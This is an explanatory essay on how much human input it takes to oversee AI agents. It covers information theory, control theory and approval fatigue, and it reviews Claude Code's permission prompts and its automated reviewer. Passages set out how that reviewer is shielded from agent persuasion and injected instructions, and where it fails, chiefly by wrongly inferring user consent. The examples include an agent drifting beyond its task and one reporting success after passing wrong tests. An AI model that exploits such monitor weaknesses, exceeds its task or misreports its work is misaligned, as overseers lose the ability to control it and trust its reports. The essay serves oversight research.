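# How much human input it takes to steer a fast-acting AI agent

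## Steering an agent: how often, how much and how quickly a person must act

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. It reads the result of each action and uses what it has read to choose the next. People give agents work in ordinary language, then let them work alone for minutes or hours. This makes them hard to control, because an agent can complete dozens of actions while a person reads about one. How much human input it takes to steer an agent depends partly on what counts as input, and a small programming job shows the main kinds.

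### One task from start to finish

Suppose a developer who maintains an online shop opens Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and types "fix the failing tests". (Tests are small programs that check whether other code does what it should.) Anthropic's official guide, *How Claude Code works*, uses the same instruction as an example and lists six steps that might follow: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Each use of a tool is an action, also called a tool call. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds the model in an agent, describes the general cycle as perceive, retrieve, plan, act and observe. A turn is the work the agent does between a human message and its next stop.

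The developer may get involved again for several reasons. Partway through, the agent may find that a test and the code are inconsistent about whether a discount applies before or after tax. Nothing in the files shows which is right, so the agent stops and asks. Next it has to wipe and rebuild the test database, and the developer's settings require permission for this. This is an approval gate, a point where the agent must wait for a yes before it acts. The developer says yes. A few minutes later the developer glances at the screen, sees the agent rewriting a payment module unrelated to the tests, and interrupts it. When the tests finally pass, the developer reads the changed lines and decides whether to merge them into the shop's code.

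Interventions are human inputs that can change what the agent does, such as an instruction, an answer, an approval, an interruption or a verdict on the finished change. They differ a good deal in what they demand of the person.

### Frequency, richness and response time

"Input bandwidth", the human input available or needed per unit of time, combines three quantities that can vary independently.

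Frequency is the number of interventions per hour or per action. If the session above lasts half an hour and contains forty actions, its five interventions come to ten an hour, or one for every eight actions. If a faster agent completes the same forty actions in fifteen minutes with the same five interventions, the developer intervenes twenty times an hour, but still once for every eight actions. Frequency also affects fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep working at once.

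Richness is how much each intervention tells the agent. A yes at an approval gate tells it very little, while a paragraph explaining how the shop calculates tax may settle a hundred later choices. The standard unit for such comparisons is the bit, which comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and a choice among eight equally likely options carries three bits, since 2³ = 8. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the average information is lower. For a yes/no answer in which "yes" has probability *p*, the average is the entropy

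H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With *p* = 0.5, each of the two terms is 0.5, so the answer carries one bit. With *p* = 0.9, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, most of it from the rare "no". If the developer is certain to say yes (*p* = 1), the entropy is zero and the agent learns nothing by asking.

A written instruction can carry far more information than a yes/no answer. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50 percent redundant, which works out to a little under 2.4 bits per character for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. At that rate, the 21 characters of "fix the failing tests" could carry about 50 bits, as much as fifty yes/no answers when yes and no are equally likely. But much of that information reflects the choice of wording and does not narrow down the task.

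The same caution applies to approvals, because entropy is only a ceiling on what an answer conveys. Let *X* be the developer's answer and *Y* the fact the agent needs, such as whether a command is safe. The uncertainty about both together is the same whichever one learns first:

H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y),

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left about *Y* once *X* is known. Rearranging gives

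H(Y) − H(Y | X) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The left side is how much the answer reveals about the fact. The right side cannot exceed H(X), the entropy of the answer, because the remaining uncertainty H(X | Y) is never negative.

How far an answer falls below the ceiling depends on how accurately the person judges commands. Suppose safe and unsafe commands are equally common. A developer who judges every command correctly conveys one bit per answer, while one who misjudges a tenth of each kind conveys 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. A developer who clicks yes or no at random conveys nothing about safety, even though the answers still have an entropy of one bit. People who must approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless, become less attentive, and this approval fatigue makes their answers less informative.

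In Shannon's theory, the information a source produces per second is the number of symbols per second times the average entropy of each symbol, and the same calculation works for a person's interventions. Twenty approvals an hour at 0.47 bits each carry at most 9.4 bits an hour, slightly less than the 10 bits in a single choice among 1,024 equally likely plans.

The measure leaves out the stakes and the response time. Shannon deliberately set aside the meaning of messages, so a "no" that saves the customer database can count for as much as a "no" to a new button colour. Response time is the time from the start of a problem until a human's correction takes effect. Ten bits count equally toward the hourly rate whether they arrive in the first minute or after the agent has finished, although they can change what the agent does only in the first case.

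### The timing condition

For a correction to prevent damage, four delays must together fit inside the time to harm, which is the time from the start of the problem until nobody can undo the damage:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect < time to harm.

The condition holds in the following case. The agent has misread the tax rule and is writing a wrong discount calculation into a separate copy of the shop's code, which goes live six hours later. The developer is in a meeting and notices after 40 minutes, takes 10 minutes to understand the error and 2 to decide what to do, and then stops the agent within a second. This takes about 52 minutes in total, so the error never reaches a customer.

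Now suppose the command to wipe the test database points by mistake at the live one, no backup exists, and the command finishes in three seconds. The developer happens to be watching but needs eight seconds to stop it: two to notice the line, four to understand it, one to decide and one to press the key. By then the orders are gone. Closer attention would hardly help, since understanding the line alone takes longer than the deletion.

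Each term can fail separately. The last, the time an intervention needs to take effect, depends heavily on the design of the stop control. According to Anthropic, pressing Esc in Claude Code cancels the running tool call immediately, whereas the agent reads a typed correction only after the tool calls in progress have finished. If the agent has just started a ten-minute test run, Esc stops it at once, but a typed correction has to wait ten minutes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, distinguishes several of these breakdowns. An error may go undetected. It may be visible but leave no meaningful chance to stop the action ("no timely intervention"). Or the person may try to stop the agent and fail to regain control, in which case the time to take effect has no upper limit.

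This worry is much older than AI agents. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it when learning machines played checkers. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) compares the human overseer to a driver whose car hits the wall before the driver can react. It warns of machines whose work is "so fast and irrevocable" that their users "have not the data to intervene" in time. Wiener regarded human action as feedback, which depends on information about the state of things. He compared an uninformed overseer to a patient with ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they send back no sense of position. An overseer with an off switch therefore also needs enough information to know when to press it.

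Wiener did not think speed alone was the trouble. He also described a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The bottles accumulate slowly, but the owner learns of the problem even more slowly. Control depends on how the two sides of the inequality compare, so a slow agent that nobody checks can be as far out of control as a fast one.

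### Making the agent wait, and making its actions reversible

An approval gate satisfies the timing condition by pausing the agent. The three seconds do not begin until someone approves the database command, so the developer can safely take twenty minutes to decide. However, the agent is idle while it waits. Forty actions of five seconds each take 3 minutes and 20 seconds; with a gate before every action and 30 seconds per approval, the same work takes more than 23 minutes.

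Waiting for approval helps only when the agent's own action is the danger. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, discusses cases in which delay benefits an attacker. If an intruder is already inside a network, an agent that pauses for permission to block the intrusion lets it continue. The paper rules out approving actions one at a time when a competent reviewer would need more time than is available. The remaining options are to authorise a limited class of actions beforehand, such as automatically expiring blocks on suspicious sources, or not to automate the task.

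The automatic expiry works on the other side of the inequality, the time to harm, which is longer when someone can reverse the action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that reversibility "converts an error into a cost". Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer who finds a bad edit an hour later can restore the earlier version. Anthropic says these checkpoints cover only changes to files. They cannot restore a remote database, recall a request to another company's system or take back a deployment. Wang and colleagues point out that an operation can be undone only if it preserved what the reversal requires, so somebody has to arrange for this before the agent acts. With a usable backup, someone could recover from the example's mistaken wipe in an afternoon, though some of the harm may be irreversible, for instance if customers have already acted on wrong information.

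### Approving, watching and reviewing

These mechanisms correspond to three forms of oversight, which people often lump together as "a human in the loop". They differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Under approval of each action, which is the strict meaning of "in the loop", the agent waits. Under supervision with the power to stop, called "on the loop", the agent carries on, and the person watching is solely responsible for acting in time. Under review afterwards, called "out of the loop", the action is already complete, and the person can only repair its effects or change what comes next.

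Real sessions mix all three. The developer's final reading of the code is a review of edits the agent has already made, but it is also an approval gate, since nothing can be merged and reach the shop without it. Zhou and colleagues list approval before execution and review after it as common patterns, along with escalation triggers, which let the agent run freely until a signal such as an irreversible operation or low confidence makes it stop and ask. With a trigger, the person intervenes less often, but safety then depends on the trigger firing in the dangerous cases.

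Claude Code lets the user choose among such arrangements. In manual mode, the agent asks before editing files or running shell commands. Another mode lets it edit files freely but still requires permission for most commands. In planning mode, it proposes a plan without changing the source files. In auto mode, now the usual starting point, an automated reviewer (a second AI model) checks most actions in place of a human and blocks the risky ones. Many decisions then don't have to wait for a person to react, but the person may never see the actions being decided on.

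Checking actions one at a time, whoever does it, can also miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), a proposal for how to build software around agents, gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends a message outside the organisation. Each step may be acceptable alone, but together they may leak data. A reviewer who sees only the request to send the message would not know that the agent had read the database, however much time they had to decide.

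### Steering and preventing damage

The examples so far have mixed two aims: getting the agent to do what the developer wants, and keeping it from doing something harmful. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design separates them. It surrounds the agent with a "behavioral envelope", a set of enforced limits on which tools it may use, what it may spend and when it must ask a human. These limits block forbidden actions, but an agent can stay within them throughout and still deliver poor or incomplete work.

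Preventing damage and steering can call for very different input. To protect the live database, the developer needs to convey perhaps one bit, "no", but it has to arrive before the command runs. Better still, the developer can withhold the database password from the agent and never have to answer. Steering tends to require more information but less speed. If the agent has picked the wrong tax rule, a bare "no" doesn't tell it which alternative is right, so a useful correction has to state the rule. That correction can often arrive twenty minutes late and waste no more than twenty minutes of work. A person might therefore prevent nearly all damage with very little input and still get the wrong program, while long and careful instructions might not stop a single command from destroying the database.

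Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. The first instruction must then include everything the person would have said along the way, both to prevent damage and to steer. This is sometimes feasible for preventing damage, because one rule against touching the live database covers every later session. It is harder for steering, because the developer who typed "fix the failing tests" did not know about the tax question until the agent ran into it.

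## The least information that keeps an unstable system under control

When the first instruction cannot cover everything, as with the tax question, a person has to send corrections while the agent works. Nobody has a formula for how much correction an AI agent needs, but control theory, the engineering of keeping machines on target, has one for far simpler systems, called the data-rate theorem. It applies to unstable systems, in which a small error grows if nobody corrects it. For example, a broom balanced on a palm falls faster the further it leans.

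### The data-rate theorem

In the simplest case, a single number x(t) describes how far the system is from its target at step t. It changes according to

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + v(t),

where u(t) is the correction, v(t) is a disturbance of limited size, and a is the factor by which an uncorrected error grows at each step. The system is unstable when |a| is greater than 1. A sensor measures x exactly, but the controller that chooses u is somewhere else and receives only R bits per step from the sensor. Under the theorem, the controller can keep the error within some fixed limit if and only if

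R > log₂|a|.

An error that grows tenfold at each step requires more than 3.32 bits per step, and one that doubles requires more than 1. If the error grows by 10 percent, about 0.14 bits per step is enough. The rate R is an average, so the sensor can meet the last requirement by sending one bit every seven steps.

The proof tracks the controller's uncertainty about the error. Suppose the controller can only place the error x within an interval of width W. After one step, the error's growth stretches the interval to |a|W. The correction doesn't narrow it, because adding a known number moves both ends equally, and the disturbance widens it slightly. Only a message from the sensor can narrow it, and R bits can distinguish at most 2^R cases. At best, the sensor divides the interval into 2^R equal pieces and reports which one contains x. So at each step the uncertainty is multiplied by |a| and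 divided by at most 2^R. If |a| is larger than 2^R, the uncertainty grows without limit, and eventually the error does too.

If a = 2 and the disturbance lies between −1 and 1, the disturbance adds 2 to the width of the interval at each step. With two bits per step, the sensor cuts the interval into four, the growth doubles the remaining piece, and the disturbance adds 2. The width settles at 4, since 4/4 × 2 + 2 = 4, and a controller that aims for the middle keeps the system within 2 units of the target. With one bit per step, the halving and doubling cancel, so the width grows by 2 every step. Three possible messages per step are enough, one fewer than two bits allow. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) proves that the minimum number of messages is the smallest whole number greater than a, even when rare disturbances can be arbitrarily large.

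The earliest versions of the theorem covered one variable and disturbances of limited size. Tatikonda and Mitter extended it to systems with several variables, and Nair and Evans to random disturbances with no upper limit, where the controller has to keep the average squared error finite. With several unstable directions, each with its own growth factor, the requirements add:

R > log₂|a₁| + log₂|a₂| + …

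The sum includes only the factors greater than 1 in size, because directions in which errors shrink by themselves add nothing to the requirement. The argument is the same as before, with a volume in place of a width. If errors double in one direction and quadruple in another, the region of uncertainty becomes eight times as large at each step, and the sensor needs more than three bits per step to shrink it.

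### A low data rate and a long delay

Suppose an error doubles every 10 seconds. With 10-second steps, a = 2, so the controller needs just over one bit per step, or just over 0.1 bit per second. One perfectly informative yes/no answer every nine seconds would be enough. Now suppose that each correction takes 60 seconds to have any effect. In that time the error doubles six times, growing to 64 times its original size. A car that started 5 centimetres from the centre of its lane would then be 3.2 metres from it, outside the lane.

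This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the error stays within *some* limit. A fixed delay raises the limit, possibly far beyond what anyone can tolerate. The same bookkeeping as before shows by how much. Let the disturbance be at most 1 unit per step, and let T be the number of steps between a measurement and the first effect of the correction based on it. The smallest error limit that the controller can guarantee is then

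(1 + |a| + … + |a|^(T−1)) + |a|^T / (2^R − |a|).

The expression in brackets comes from disturbances that occurred after the measurement, so the message could not include them. It depends on the delay but not on R. The other term comes from the error caused by the message's coarseness, which grew while the correction was in transit.

In the example with a = 2 and two bits per step, the limit is 2 units when the correction takes effect at the next step (T = 1). An extra 60 seconds makes T = 7 and raises the limit to 127 + 64 = 191. An unlimited data rate would only lower it to 127, so a person who is a minute late gains little by writing longer messages. The timing condition in the previous section is a separate requirement, and no number of bits can make up for failing to meet it.

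Delay is even more harmful when messages can contain mistakes. In Shannon's theory, a sender can make a noisy channel reliable by spreading a message over many symbols, but a controller has no time to wait for them all. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that control requires the chance that the controller still has a message wrong to fall quickly enough with each further step. When an error doubles at each step, its square quadruples, so this chance must fall more than fourfold per step to keep the average squared error finite. If a developer sometimes approves the wrong thing, how soon a second look would catch the mistake can matter as much as how often mistakes happen.

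### Sending input only when the error is large

In event-triggered control, the sensor sends the controller a message only when the error passes a threshold, whereas on a fixed schedule it sends messages even when nothing has gone wrong. *Machine Learning in Event-Triggered Control* (2020), a review, describes the usual rule as comparing the current state with the last one the sensor transmitted. Designers often add a minimum interval between messages so that the sensor cannot send an endless number in a short time.

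Åström and Bernhardsson (2002) showed in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* that, for some simple systems, intervening only when the error reaches a threshold gives better control than intervening on a fixed schedule. Suppose the error wanders at random, so that its expected square grows by 1 each minute, and every intervention resets it to zero. With an intervention every 10 minutes, the expected squared error rises from 0 to 10 between interventions and has a mean of 5. With an intervention whenever the error reaches a threshold d in either direction, the average wait is d² minutes and the mean squared error is d²/6. A mean of 5 then requires a d² of 30, or one intervention every 30 minutes on average. The threshold method needs a third as many interventions because a fixed schedule often intervenes when the error is small and reaches some large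 errors late.

The saving from event-triggered control depends on how one measures performance. *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ2 gain of h∞ optimal periodic control and transmit at a smaller average rate* (2023) uses a common measure, the worst-case ratio of error to disturbance, and shows that event-triggered control cannot both improve on the best periodic controller and transmit less often on average. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) derives a minimum long-run data rate for event-triggered control too, and finds that unknown disturbances and delays never lower it.

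Event-triggering also assumes that something is measuring the error all the time. This is easy for a thermostat, but for a developer supervising an agent, watching is most of the work. A rule like "interrupt only when the agent is badly off course" therefore saves typing but little attention. With the escalation triggers that Zhou and colleagues describe, software does the watching.

### What a person can supply

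Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. The two biologists count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and ignore variations that make no difference to the task. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which at five characters per word is 10 characters per second. Each character carries only about one bit, because a reader can usually guess it from what came before. (Shannon's 1948 figure of 2.4 bits left out patterns longer than about eight letters; the lower one comes from his experiments of 1951.)

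Human information rates are also low in tasks that finger speed does not limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder memorised the arrangement in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds absorbed about 18 bits per second, while the record for memorising binary digits over five minutes is about 5 bits per second.

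Ten bits per second is a round number within a wide range of estimates. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second for choosing between responses in a laboratory to as much as 50 for recognising objects. A comparison of 17 languages puts speech at 39, but the figure for listening to a narrator is 13, so the estimate depends a good deal on how one counts predictability. Many of the figures also describe exceptional people, whereas volunteers in the study behind the typing estimate averaged 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024), or about 4 bits per second.

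The main published objection to the estimate is that it leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals used to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Pruszynski later made this argument in a comment, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). Sauerbrei found Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

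Much of this dispute is about what to count as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, points out that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder does not. For steering an agent, it seems right to count only signals that change the input the agent receives, which excludes the muscle signals that keep a developer upright in a chair.

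Ten bits per second is a hundred times what the error in the example requires, but when errors grow faster or there are more of them, delay can limit a person's control well before data rate does. An error that doubles every tenth of a second requires ten bits per second, and someone who takes one second to react would find it 1,024 times as large. A hundred separate errors that each double every 10 seconds require the same total rate, but Zheng and Meister note that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. At one second per error, the last in the queue would have doubled almost ten times before its turn came.

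The body gets around this by dividing control between fast reflexes and slower planning, which Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) analyse in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*. A mountain biker's reflexes handle bumps, while the biker sees a bend early enough for slow, deliberate steering to work. Similarly, reviewing an agent's plan before it starts work lets the developer see in advance where the agent will need steering, at least where the plan shows it.

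### Where AI agents depart from the theorem

To apply the theorem to an agent, one could treat x as the gap between what the agent is doing and what its user wants, and the person's attention as the narrow channel. The error would then grow when the agent builds new work on an early mistake. But nobody knows the growth factor, and it may vary a lot between mistakes in the same session. If the agent runs reliable tests and fixes what they catch, those errors shrink on their own and, under the theorem, require no human input. The model doesn't cover irreversible errors, such as deleting a database, because in its equation a large enough correction can cancel any error.

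The theorem also assumes that the controller knows a. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies systems where it doesn't. If x lies between 10 and 12 and a is exactly 2, the next error lies between 20 and 24 before any correction, a width of 4. If a could be anything from 1.9 to 2.1, the range is 19 to 25.2, a width of 6.2. The controller needs extra bits because it doesn't know a exactly. When a can vary unpredictably by more than 1 in either direction at every step, even perfect measurements of x cannot guarantee control. A developer who can't predict how an agent will respond to a correction has a similar problem and may have to check the agent after each one.

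An agent needs less input if it can predict what the user wants. If there are 16 ways to do a job and the user is equally likely to want any of them, specifying one takes four bits. If the agent knows the user well enough to give one of them a 90 percent chance and divide the rest equally, the average falls to about 0.86 bits. Zheng and Meister make the same point about a paralysed person with a robotic exoskeleton. If the machine predicts the likely requests, a command needs only a few words, such as "sip beer". When a user seems to steer an agent with very little input, much of the information was already available to the agent from its training, the files or earlier sessions.

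The saving carries a risk, because the agent's favourite is wrong in one case out of ten. In the data-rate theorem, the sensor and controller share the correct target, which is zero. An agent that has misunderstood the goal measures its progress against the wrong target. If the shop's tests contain the wrong tax rule, the agent can make every test pass and report success. The measured error is then zero, no trigger fires, and the developer has no reason to send the few bits that would correct the mistake. The difficulty with this kind of failure is finding out that a correction is needed, which the theorem assumes is already known.

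### Recent attempts to measure the capacity of oversight

Nobody appears to have applied the data-rate theorem to human oversight of AI. The closest work, from 2025 and 2026, instead uses Shannon's channel capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models the person who gives feedback to an AI system as a channel with two stages, from what the person wants to their judgement, and from that judgement to the feedback. The feedback cannot carry more information about the person's wishes than the lower-capacity stage can transmit. Letting someone give more detailed feedback therefore helps little if they haven't had time to form a judgement. The model has no term for *a*, the rate at which errors grow while the feedback is on its way.

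*Minimal Oversight* (2026) is closer to the situation of a developer with an agent, since it covers how to allocate a limited amount of checking across delegated tasks. In its basic model, each task comes out right or wrong, and checking lowers the chance of an error. Suppose the error rate is 20 percent without a check and 2 percent with one, and a person checks a quarter of the tasks. If the user of the results knows which tasks were checked, each result carries about 0.42 bits on average; without that record, it carries about 0.38. A log of the checks therefore makes the results more informative, even though it prevents no errors. The paper does not solve the case in which the overseer adapts fully to earlier results, as a developer following a session normally would.

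Both papers, like the data-rate theorem, assume that an overseer's capacity doesn't depend on the workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) instead models a human reviewer who tires. It compares a guard program that refers five of a coding agent's actions to the reviewer each day with one that refers five hundred. Because the reviewer tires, the second guard has "more oversight and the worse outcome", and the safest number of referrals is below the maximum. The study applied simulated fatigue to real scored actions and involved no human reviewers.

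## Approving every action: permission prompts in Claude Code

*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated a reviewer who gets tired, and until August 2026 Claude Code put real people in much the same position. By default, it asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's engineering post on the system that replaced this default, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that users accepted 93 percent of prompts and that approval fatigue set in over time.

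Users had several ways to avoid the prompts. A sandbox keeps the agent's tools from doing damage outside it, but someone has to configure it for each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. An allow-rule lets Claude Code run a certain kind of command without asking. Bypass mode, which is started with an option called "dangerously skip permissions", turns off the prompts altogether.

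In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 5 percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Without an automated reviewer, then, many users would have had no review at all.

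### What a yes can convey

By August 2026 Anthropic put the approval rate for permission prompts at 97 percent. Users were much harder to please when Claude Code showed them a plan, and rejected 39 percent of those. The entropy formula gives the most that an average answer can carry:

permission prompt: 0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06 ≈ 0.19 bit

plan: 0.61 × 0.71 + 0.39 × 1.36 ≈ 0.96 bit

Each product multiplies how often people give an answer by how many bits that answer carries. A yes to a permission prompt carries about 0.04 bits, and a no carries about 5 bits. On average, one answer about a plan can carry as much information as five answers to permission prompts.

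Even 0.19 bit is an overestimate, because some answers are easy to predict from the command. Suppose nine in ten prompts are for commands that users always approve, and users approve the rest 70 percent of the time. The overall approval rate is still 97 percent, but the average information per answer falls to about 0.09 bit.

This doesn't prove that people weren't reading the prompts. If 97 percent of the commands were harmless and useful, a perfectly attentive developer would have approved just as many. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, even the most careful reviewer can convey only 0.011 bit per command, on average, about whether it is dangerous. Nearly all the value of reviewing comes from an occasional "no", which may prevent the loss of a database.

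The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. Someone who rejects a plan may want a different program, so the 39 percent probably reflects steering more than protection from damage. It still suggests that plans are a good place to ask for input, especially since a user who rejects one can also explain what to do instead. But testing whether people read permission prompts requires showing them a command they should refuse.

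### A trial with one dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

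The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while the automated reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer, people caught 6. If both had checked every command, together they would have stopped 89.6 percent, barely more than the reviewer alone. An inattentive person therefore adds little protection beyond the reviewer, at least for commands like these.

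Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains some of the drop, but people who click through prompts quickly also see more of them, so careless testers may have been overrepresented among those who reached the fiftieth. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

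Fatigue also explains less of the overall result than the drop suggests, since people missed five dangerous commands in six at the start. If frequent breaks had kept every tester at that early level, detection would have risen only from 13.6 percent to about 17 percent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumed a reviewer who catches everything when fresh and 20 percent when exhausted, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent when fresh.

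### How the automated reviewer works

Auto mode checks only actions that could do real damage. The agent can read and search without review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits with version control. The reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

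The reviewer is a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the reviewer's input so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the results of the agent's tools, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking. If that check blocks the action, the reviewer looks at it again, reasons at length, and makes the final decision.

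The reviewer is instructed to judge what a command would actually do, and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. If a user types "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation, because the job may belong to someone else.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or shuts the agent down if no user is present. False alarms alone should rarely trigger either response. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, so an agent doing nothing wrong would take about 5,000 actions to reach twenty blocks.

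The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent. The longer look removes most of these errors but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's test on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, the quick check missed 6.6 percent and the full reviewer missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the full reviewer's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The full reviewer also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

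In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic says it has found no change to the instructions that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit. The difficulty begins with the user's message, which was too short to specify how far the agent could go, so a reviewer working from the same message has to guess.

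These error rates let us estimate how much each answer reveals about whether a command is dangerous, if we again assume that one command in a thousand is. A person who refuses 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and 3 percent of the harmless ones conveys about 0.00015 bit per answer, or 1 percent of the information needed to tell which commands are dangerous. A reviewer that blocks 89 percent of the dangerous commands and 0.4 percent of the harmless ones conveys about 0.0065 bit, or more than half. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different settings, but the fortyfold gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

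Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

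This comparison is useful because the code and the consequences were real, but it is weaker evidence than the trial. Users chose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may give their agents different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag many auto-mode sessions in which the reviewer had already blocked the harmful action, those sessions would lower the auto-mode figure without showing that auto mode is safer overall.

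### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have studied this kind of failure in people who search images for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage. Wolfe and colleagues ran the first experiment on it in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that experiment missed the target 7 percent of the time when it appeared in half of the images, and 30 percent of the time when it appeared in 1 percent of them.

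Such misses may occur because people want more evidence before they report a target, not because they have become worse at telling targets from everything else. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in how much evidence people wanted, but no significant change in their ability to distinguish targets. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller.

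A short calculation shows why someone might raise the bar. Suppose each command gives the reader an impression of danger, a number that varies around 0 for harmless commands and around 3 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reader refuses any command whose number is above a threshold. If half the commands are dangerous, a threshold of 1.5 leads to the fewest mistakes, and the reader misses 7 percent of the dangerous ones, as in Wolfe's experiment. If only 1 percent are dangerous, the best threshold is

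1.5 + ln(99)/3 ≈ 3.03,

where 99 is the number of harmless commands for each dangerous one. Moving the threshold cuts the overall error rate from 6.7 percent to 0.6 percent. It also means that the reader misses 51 percent of the dangerous commands.

A person who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore approve many of the rare dangerous commands. This approach treats all mistakes as equally bad, but approving the wrong deletion could destroy a database, while refusing a harmless command delays the developer by only a minute or so.

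Expertise doesn't seem to help much. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30 percent of cancers when the images were mixed into their ordinary clinical work, and 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

People can miss a rare kind of danger even if they often see other kinds. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports Mitroff and Biggs's study of a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Similarly, a developer who sees many commands that need a closer look may still miss one that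 copies passwords to an outside server.

However, a shifted threshold can't fully explain the misses with permission prompts. It assumes that people look at each item and judge it, and Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have exceeded even a high threshold. Testers probably missed most of them because they barely read the prompt. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a similar explanation for visual search in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people.

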